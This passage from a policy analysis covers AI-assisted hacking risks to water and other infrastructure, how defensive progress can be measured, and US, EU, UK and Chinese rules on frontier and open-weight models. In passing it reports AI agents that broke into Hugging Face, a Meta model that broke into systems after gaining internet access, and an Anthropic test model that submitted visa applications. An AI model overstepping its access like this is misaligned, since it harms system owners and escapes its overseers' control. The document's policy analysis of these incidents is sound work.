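Rapid7 also found an average of three days between the disclosure of a serious flaw and its first exploitation. But Grams IT warns against rushing to install Microsoft's updates, because recent ones have had many faults of their own. Between The Hacks' *Black October and Cybersecurity's Urgency Problem* recommends starting with flaws that attackers are already using on systems they can reach. That advice suits a utility with one technician, who could not install hundreds of patches in a week.

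Faster patching would not have stopped every attack. In what Grams IT considers the month's most serious incident, intruders used a backup service's login credentials to enter its customers' Microsoft accounts. One security firm counted at least 162 affected organisations among its own clients.

### Lambert's second thoughts

Nathan Lambert considers GLM-5.3 about as capable as Mythos. He took the lack of known attacks with it as a sign that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after the October disclosures, Lambert (2026) largely stands by this view but is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. He now expects a costly period in which the industry has to change how it works with software. He still thinks some people exaggerated the danger, and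 he distinguishes extra work for technology companies from failures of public infrastructure.

Lambert's original argument has a gap that the October figures don't fill. When GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been repairing software with Mythos Preview for more than four months. An attacker with the same model in April could have looked for the 271 Firefox flaws before Mozilla fixed them. The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release may therefore be partly a result of the early access that Lambert treats as unnecessary. Other possible explanations are that attackers were slow to adopt the model, or that finding flaws was never what held most of them back.

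The October disclosures are just as ambiguous. Disclosed flaws are usually ones that defenders found and fixed, so a surge in disclosures can suggest that early access is working. The surge also gives attackers a long list of weaknesses to try on anyone who updates slowly.

### How to tell whether defence is gaining

Counting the flaws that defenders find is a poor way to measure progress. A better one would be the share of serious flaws that are closed on real systems before attackers can use them:

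share closed in time = (flaws fixed in time ÷ flaws found) × share of systems updated in time

Suppose models find 1,000 serious flaws, software developers fix 600 of them before open-weight models catch up, and users update 70% of the affected systems by then. The share closed in time is 42%. If a better model finds 2,000 flaws and nothing else changes, its developer can announce twice as many discoveries, but the share closed in time falls to 21%. Finding the additional flaws doesn't make anyone less safe, because they already existed. The lower share reflects how much repair work is left. A flaw behind a working gateway should also count as closed, because otherwise the measure would penalise plants that cannot install patches.

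The signatories of the August letter suggest measuring how many organisations are protected, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. These measures are sensible, but security companies would be reporting on their own customers and could count an organisation as protected largely because it had bought a product. Utilities would also have to share information about their weaknesses, which they have good reason to keep private. An independent body could collect this information and publish only totals.

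Even a high share would not prove that the AI programmes caused it. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot help every utility at once, so they could choose at random which eligible applicants to help first. After a year, outside researchers could compare the two groups' exposed controllers, repair times and successful intrusions. Serious attacks on any one utility are rare, so a difference in repair times would probably appear long before a difference in outages.

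## What have governments done, and what else is proposed?

As of early December 2026, most binding rules relevant to the two threats apply to infrastructure operators, not AI developers. The main exception is the European Union, whose AI Act also regulates the most powerful models. The United States has mostly asked developers to cooperate voluntarily, and has offered water utilities help while requiring little of them.

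| Measure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most powerful models | Applied from August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Law in force |
| EU NIS2 directive, security of essential services | Adopted 2022, national laws due October 2024 | Law in force |
| California's law on frontier AI | January 1, 2026 | State law in force |
| US Executive Order 14409 | June 2, 2026 | In force, but binds only federal agencies |
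| US framework for testing models | August 2026 | Voluntary, unpublished |
| White House accord with AI developers | September 2026 | Voluntary |
| US FRONTIER Act and Water Cyber Shield Act | Before Congress in August 2026 | Bills |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Before Parliament in April 2026 | Bill |

American bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

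### The American order and the unpublished framework

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) sets out the current American approach to models with strong hacking skills. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of these skills, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to require a licence for new models.

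Other parts of the order are meant to help defenders. CISA has to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Agencies also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them and decides which patches are most urgent. The clearinghouse could be more useful than another scanning programme, since some open-source maintainers already can't keep up with the flaw reports they receive.

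The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers. This provision targets deliberate misuse. The main federal hacking law would be hard to use against a company whose agents broke into a system by accident, because it generally requires prosecutors to show that someone acted knowingly or intentionally.

Officials presented the resulting framework to leading AI companies on August 4. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. It also states that nothing in it should restrict open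 models after release. The executive order does not distinguish between open and closed models. At the August 4 meeting, officials told companies that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

As a defence against misuse, this review seems to cover the wrong models. It would include closed models, whose developers can still monitor users and cut them off, but exclude open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. The exclusion makes more sense if the aim is early warning, because closed models have been reaching new levels of hacking ability months before open-weight ones. But a month's warning is short for a plant that needs nine months to install a repair.

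The framework does little about accidental swarms. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released, so a review just before launch would have come too late. During the review, the developer would reportedly have to limit its own employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs, which might help a little. Nolan points out that many earlier proposals ignored companies' internal use of unreleased models.

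### Inquiries and the Super Intelligence Force

The Hugging Face incident led to official inquiries within weeks. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing and that a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Advocacy groups asked for a federal investigation. These were early steps, and neither the subcommittee nor the attorneys general had accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

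Nolan reports that Meta soon became the third large developer to disclose a break-in by one of its models, which happened after a testing company's setup error gave the model internet access. IST found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed different amounts of detail about their incidents, and asked what a standard disclosure form should contain.

In September, the White House agreed an Accord on Super Intelligence with six developers, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". In October he set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted a charter on October 15 giving it until about February 12, 2027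 to settle how the government should handle the technology.

The task force's remit covers both threats. It has commissioned a report on AI risk that will cover critical infrastructure as well as "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

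The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but it is unclear how they could enforce this. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Daws reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards.

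The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would make oversight of frontier AI more formal by setting up a civilian-led federal framework. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told Fortune that this work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

States have gone further than Congress. California's law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York passed a similar law, due to take effect on January 1, 2027. A federal bill that would have suspended conflicting state laws for three years has stalled in the House, according to Enterprise DNA, a data-training company.

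### Help for American water systems

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has little power to make water companies improve their cybersecurity. In 2023, it issued a memo that added cybersecurity to the regular inspections of water systems. The EPA withdrew the memo after Missouri, Arkansas, Iowa and two water industry associations sued, calling it an unfunded mandate, according to ACSH's *America’s Drinking Water Infrastructure at Risk*.

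A 2018 law still requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and to keep an emergency plan. More than 70% of the systems the EPA inspected from September 2023 broke basic requirements of this law, according to the law firm McGlinchey. The inspected systems may not be typical, but given this rate of violations, a new requirement would probably achieve little without inspectors and practical help.

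Federal help has been small so far. In August 2025, the EPA offered about $9 million in grants to protect water systems against natural hazards and cyberattacks, but only to systems serving at least 10,000 people. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reports that six systems would share the money and that nothing guaranteed they would spend it on cybersecurity (FDD, 2025).

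The attacks of July 2026 prompted a larger effort. On August 31, the administration began Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot that gives Texas utilities free security services from federal and state agencies and private companies. FDD's *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026) describes several other proposals:

- The Water Cyber Shield Act would have the EPA set security standards, assess utilities and make them correct serious weaknesses. Its sponsors propose spending $600 million a year on water cybersecurity.
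- The industry would prefer to write the requirements through a new organisation of its own, mainly for utilities that serve 3,300 people or more.
- Another bill would help small utilities pay to join WaterISAC, the industry's information-sharing group. Only about 1% of community water systems belong to it.
- Both chambers' versions of the Farm Bill would fund travelling specialists, called circuit riders, to help rural utilities with cybersecurity.

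Sending out circuit riders may be the most practical idea for small utilities. In a year-long pilot, the riders carried out 24 full assessments, contacted utilities nearly 300 times, and found that utilities responded best to help given in person and in plain language. A national programme would need many more riders. Visiting 45,000 small systems once every five years would take 180 riders if each assessed 50 a year.

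Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026) argue in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* that existing efforts are well intentioned but don't address the underlying causes. Their five-part federal plan would strengthen the defences of large utilities, give smaller ones hands-on help and provide federal support for both. They would treat large and small utilities differently because about 450 large and 4,500 medium-sized systems serve most Americans, while some 45,000 systems serve 3,300 people or fewer and often have no security staff.

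That division seems right. Large utilities are attractive targets for foreign states, and they can employ specialists, so standards can change what they do. A town with one technician is more likely to need somebody to remove the exposed modem. But the plan depends on federal agencies having enough staff. *America's Water Systems Are Under Attack. We Are Not Ready* (Noyes, 2026) accuses the administration of "gutting" the government's cybersecurity capabilities just when utilities need them.

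### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the country's 2018 security rules for essential services. As introduced in November 2025, the bill would also cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computer systems, and require a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours. It was still going through Parliament in April 2026, when two ministers described it in an open letter to businesses (Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*). They also cited an AISI estimate that the abilities of the leading models were doubling every four months, a rate at which those abilities would have more than doubled between the bill's introduction and the letter.

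The bill regulates services, not AI models. Britain's Labour Party promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for companies that develop the most powerful models, but Kendall and Jarvis don't mention a bill to do this in their letter. They point instead to AISI's tests, but AISI has no legal power to stop a model's release.

The EU's AI Act regulates models directly. Developers of most open models are exempt from some duties, such as preparing technical documentation for regulators. They lose this exemption if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident.

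Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to withdraw a model from the market. For an open-weight model, the testing before release matters much more than this power, because withdrawal doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. The Act may not cover some accidental swarms, because it generally exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market.

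NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of essential services, covers sectors including energy, water, banking and digital infrastructure. Organisations it covers must manage their cyber risks, including by securing their suppliers, keeping backups and planning for a crisis. They must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. Senior managers have to approve the security measures and can be liable for failures. These duties apply whether an intruder or the organisation's own AI agents caused the disruption. NIS2 generally exempts small organisations, though they are often the ones that most need help.

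China has encouraged open release. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 supports international open-source communities. Two months later, a national standards committee published a safety framework which warns that flaws in an open model can spread to the products built on it. Neither document is binding. China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, calls in general terms for better monitoring of AI risks. Companies must register many public AI services before offering them in China, but this doesn't control what people abroad do with downloaded weights. None of these measures sets specific legal limits on running large groups of agents. The company that made GLM-5.3 announced the clearest recent case of caution, a two-week delay in publishing the model's weights.

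### Which policies reach which threat?

| Policy | Accidental swarms | Misuse of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Partly, if testers run many agents together | Yes, if open models are included |
| Limits on releasing weights | Hardly | Yes, but only for future models |
| Liability | Yes, if the owners can be identified | Weakly, since attackers are hard to find |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Mainly through victims' reports |
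| Duties on operators | Yes | Yes |
| Public funding for defence | Yes | Yes |

One proposal would require a federal test before a model's release, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the testers could not block the release, which would weaken the test. Developers could also release a model if the testers missed a deadline, so the rule would have little force unless the agency had enough staff to test models on time. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models under voluntary agreements, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes, so it would not have to start from scratch.

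Limits on release could use the capability thresholds and levels of access that the Centre for Future Generations has proposed. Such limits are the only policy here that stops an attacker from obtaining a dangerous model, but they do almost nothing about accidental swarms, because these can run equally well on closed models.

Liability gives companies a financial reason to supervise their agents. It works best when one company owns all the agents involved, as at Hugging Face. In the example of the overloaded clearing service, a court would struggle to divide blame among several thousand firms. The developer of an open-weight model is easier to find than an attacker, but holding it responsible for every crime committed with the model could end open release. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, cover software but exempt free and open-source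 software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Incident reporting needs a clear definition of an incident. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring infrastructure operators to report serious cyberattacks, but IST wrote four years later that the government had still not settled which attacks count as serious enough to report. A definition limited to attacks would exclude most accidental swarms. The law would be more useful for both threats if operators had to report serious disruptions whatever the cause, as they must under NIS2.

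Public funding and duties on operators address both threats because they don't depend on knowing who sent a command or which model wrote it. They also work against models that are already public. But they do nothing about the source of the danger, so utilities have to keep improving their defenses as the models improve.

### Objections to stricter rules

An American limit on releasing model weights would not stop anyone from downloading a Chinese model, and Chinese companies have published the strongest open-weight models for hacking. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios, for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that there is "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. A limit that only the United States adopted would therefore achieve little at present, though it would matter more if an American company were about to publish a model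 well ahead of the others. The EU's AI Act covers foreign developers too, because it applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, but fining a foreign company that has no business there would be difficult. Daws reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations advised the task force to include both open-weight security and talks with China among its priorities.

Smaller developers worry that limits will entrench the largest companies, which can best afford testing and lawyers. Nolan reports that open-source developers could be hurt even if the August framework leaves them out, because customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". A high threshold based on dangerous abilities would spare most small developers, and the government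 could pay for the tests. But companies cannot plan around a threshold they cannot see, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the government will share it with developers only "as appropriate". Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, but less reason to hide the procedure and the names of the trusted partners.

A company can ignore voluntary rules when they become expensive. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complains that the United States still lacks a "statutory, predictable process" for evaluating these models, according to TechCentral.ie. The best argument for voluntary rules is that they can be written quickly. Officials produced the August framework in about two months, whereas the 2022 reporting law still lacked basic definitions after four years. That speed is a good reason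 to start with voluntary rules, but not to rely on them once a company has a commercial reason to refuse.

Small utilities cannot pay for new mandates, and the lawsuit over the EPA's memo shows that they and their states will resist unfunded ones. The Water Cyber Shield Act's $600 million a year would come to about $12,000 for each of the country's roughly 50,000 systems, enough for a gateway at some sites but not for a permanent specialist. Exempting small systems would avoid the cost but leave some 45,000 of them with no new protection. Congress could instead require a few inexpensive measures from every system, such as taking controllers off the public internet, and pay traveling technicians, known as circuit riders, to help carry them out. *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks* (Teale, 2026) reports that federal and state lawmakers proposed new funding within weeks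 of the July attacks. But utilities will need money for upkeep every year, even when no attack has been in the news.
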